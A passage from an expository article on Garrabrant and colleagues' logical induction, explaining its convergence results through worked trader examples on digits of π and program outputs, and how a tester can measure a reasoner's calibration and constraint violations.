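- **Theorems.** If every φ_n is a theorem, P_n(φ_n) tends to 1. If Γ refutes every φ_n, it tends to 0.
- **Linear constraints.** If a linear relation holds between the truth values of the nth sentences on several lists in every completion, the day-n probabilities satisfy it with an error that tends to 0. The coefficients must stay bounded.
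- **Frequencies.** If Γ settles every φ_n, and the frequency of truth is p on every part of the list that an efficient strategy can select, even by reading the market's prices, then P_n(φ_n) tends to p.

They compare the result on theorems to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced correct formulas faster than anyone could prove them. Once Hardy had checked enough of them, he had reason to trust the next one before seeing a proof.

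Matching the nth sentence with day n is only a convention. If a program can list φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ... quickly, it can also list φ_1, φ_4, φ_9, ... quickly. The reasoner therefore also learns to believe the theorem φ_(n²) by day n, long before day n².

### A trader who bets on a frequency

An example shows how the proof of the result on frequencies works. Let φ_n be the sentence that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit is so remote that the process needs far more than n days to compute it. Assume that a tenth of these sentences are true, and that no efficient strategy can select a part of the list in which a different fraction are true. Suppose also that the price of φ_n on day n is below 6 cents for infinitely many n.

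Suppose a trader buys only φ_n on day n. At 6 cents or less, it buys as much as its limit allows. Between 6 and 8 cents, the amount it buys falls linearly to zero, so its orders vary continuously with the price. Its limit is one unsettled share in total. For example, if it owns 0.7 of a share in digits that nobody has computed, it can buy at most 0.3 of a share more.

The trader also has to find out which digits the process has settled. Because a full check might take too long, it runs only a polynomial number of checking steps each day and treats a digit as unsettled until a check succeeds. It eventually detects every settled digit, though it may do so late.

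The trader's total purchases therefore grow without limit. Suppose instead that it bought less than half a share in total after some day. The process eventually settles everything the trader bought before then, and the trader detects this. From that point it has less than half a share unsettled, so the next time the price falls below 6 cents it buys more than half a share, which contradicts the assumption.

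The trader's purchases are themselves a selection from the list, made by an efficient strategy that reads the prices. By assumption, the fraction of its shares that are in true sentences tends to 10%, so from some day on it is at least 9%. If the trader has bought V shares by then, it has paid at most 0.08V dollars. At most one share is unsettled, and some open world may count that share as worthless. In every open world its net worth is therefore at least

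0.09V − 1 − 0.08V = 0.01V − 1 dollars.

| Shares bought | Cost at most | Worth at least | Net worth at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $8 | $8 | $0 |
| 1,000 | $80 | $89 | $9 |
| 10,000 | $800 | $899 | $99 |

The trader makes only finitely many purchases before the fraction reaches 9%, so its early losses are also bounded. Because its gains are unbounded, it exploits the market. A similar trader sells if the price is above 14 cents on infinitely many days, and other traders use thresholds closer to 10 cents. The price in a logical inductor must therefore tend to 10 cents.

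The result on theorems is a special case. Every selection from a list of theorems has a truth frequency of 1, so the same trader, with thresholds just below $1, profits whenever theorems stay underpriced.

### Three outputs that must sum to 1

Suppose that prg returns 0, 1 or 2 on every input. The price of "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" on day n then tends to $1 by the result on theorems, even if no general proof exists. That result does not cover the separate prices of the three outputs.

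Suppose "prg(n) = 0", "prg(n) = 1" and "prg(n) = 2" cost 50, 40 and 30 cents on day n. A trader sells one share of each for a total of $1.20. Once the process has run prg(n), exactly one of the sentences is true, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 20 cents. Until then, there may be open worlds in which all three are true and it owes $3, a loss of $1.80. The trader therefore sells no further set until the process has settled this one, so that these possible losses don't add up. If the prices added up to 80 cents, it would buy one share of each instead. If either error occurred on infinitely many days, the trader's gains would grow without bound, so the sum must tend to 1.

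The individual prices can still move a great deal as the reasoner learns more. Suppose a second program, helper, often returns 17 on inputs for which prg returns 2. For some large n, the reasoner's probabilities might develop like this:

| What she has learned | prg(n) = 0 | prg(n) = 1 | prg(n) = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about this input | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 1 |
| helper(n) = 17 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1 |
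| prg(n) = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Her guess in the second row turned out badly, but her probabilities were consistent with each other throughout. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that, for large enough n, the error in the sum stays small on every day after n.

The same theorem covers more complicated relations. If exactly three of seven sentences are true for each n, the sum of their probabilities approaches 3, even if nobody can tell which three are true. If prg returns 0 whenever helper returns an error, "prg(n) = 0" eventually becomes at least about as probable as "helper(n) returns an error". The reasoner who was certain of both prg(n) = 0 and prg(n) = 1 for every uncomputed n violates such a constraint every day, so she can't be a logical inductor.

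### No date for "eventually"

By all these results, for any margin there is a day after which the error stays within that margin, but they don't specify the day. No program can calculate it for every list of theorems, because a list may repeat a single theorem forever, and no program can calculate for every theorem when its price comes close to $1, as shown in the section on betting.

For the algorithm described there, the proofs bound how much a trader can gain, but the bound is extremely weak. Suppose trader number 20 has a budget of $1, buys the nth theorem on some list when it costs less than 90 cents, and owns at most one unsettled share at a time. Its weight in the combined trader is 1/2^21, so by the same calculation as for the swing trader, it can gain at most about $6.3 million. Each purchase gains at least 10 cents, so the bound allows up to 63 million profitable purchases.

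If the process needs 2^n days to settle the nth theorem, a share bought on day 20 ties up the trader's money until about day 1,000,000. The next share then ties it up until about day 2^1,000,000. This trader alone could allow 63 million such rounds, with any number of errors during each wait. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose their traders to make the proofs easy and that cleverer ones would profit sooner, but they give no useful rate.

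The results also guarantee nothing about the price of a particular sentence on a particular day. The price of "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" on day 1,000 may be among the finitely many exceptions the results allow, since a logical inductor remains one after any change to its first 1,000 price lists. Belonging to many lists of sentences does help. For instance, "prg(32) = 17" belongs to both "prg(n) = 17" and "prg(32) = n", and the reasoner has to learn the patterns in both, but she may not have learned them by the day someone needs the answer.

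The results still improve on limit tests. They rule out a reasoner who keeps making the same mistake about new sentences forever, but they allow one who makes it for the first trillion days and then stops.

### What a tester can measure

A tester can't establish what a process will eventually do by watching it, but she can measure how well it has done on a series of questions. Constraint violations are the easiest to measure because she doesn't need to know any answers, so she can check even computations that nobody will ever finish. For each of 1,000 new inputs, she can ask for the probabilities of prg's three possible outputs and record how far their sum is from 1.

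Checking a reasoner's calibration requires knowing which claims are true. A reasoner is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims she assigns 80% probability turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a logical inductor's day-n price for the nth sentence on a list of settled claims keeps returning to a given range, and the frequency of true sentences on those days converges, then that frequency converges to a value in the range.

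A reasoner can be well calibrated and still give poor probabilities. Suppose she gives 80% to each of 100 claims. She knows that 50 of them are true, and 30 of the other 50 turn out to be true. Her calibration looks perfect because 80 claims are true, but she should have given the first group 100% and the second 60%. A tester can expose this by checking calibration separately for each subject, or for groups chosen by any other simple rule. A logical inductor has to pass such tests in the long run. If an efficient strategy selects claims using the prices, and the average difference between price and truth on the selected claims converges, that average converges to 0.

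Related questions can also make a good reasoner look bad. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list made of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on, in which all the sentences in a block are equivalent to the claim that one particular remote digit of π is even. Someone who can't compute the digits should give each sentence 50%, and they show that a logical inductor learns to do so if the digits are unpredictable. But suppose the block of 1,000 is true and the next block, of 10,000, is false. After the block of 1,000, at least 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences so far are true, or 90%. After the block of 10,000, at most 1,111 of 11,111 are true, or 10%. The reasoner's 50% therefore looks much too low after one block and much too high after the next, even though it was the right probability for someone who couldn't compute the digits.

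The tester should therefore count each block as one question, or leave enough time between questions for the reasoner to learn the earlier answers. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that when questions are spaced this way, a logical inductor's average error tends to 0, whether or not the fraction of the selected sentences that are true converges.

These measurements distinguish between the two reasoners in the section on computability. Both have the same limits, but for every uncomputed digit of π, the first gives 10% to "this digit is a 7" and the second gives 97%. Suppose both give 10% to each of the other nine values. Before computing any digits, the tester can see that the first reasoner's ten probabilities for a digit add up to 1 and the second's add up to 1.87. If the tester then computes 1,000 of the digits and finds about 100 sevens, the first reasoner's 10% matches the result, while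 the second has given 97% to 1,000 claims, about 900 of which are false.
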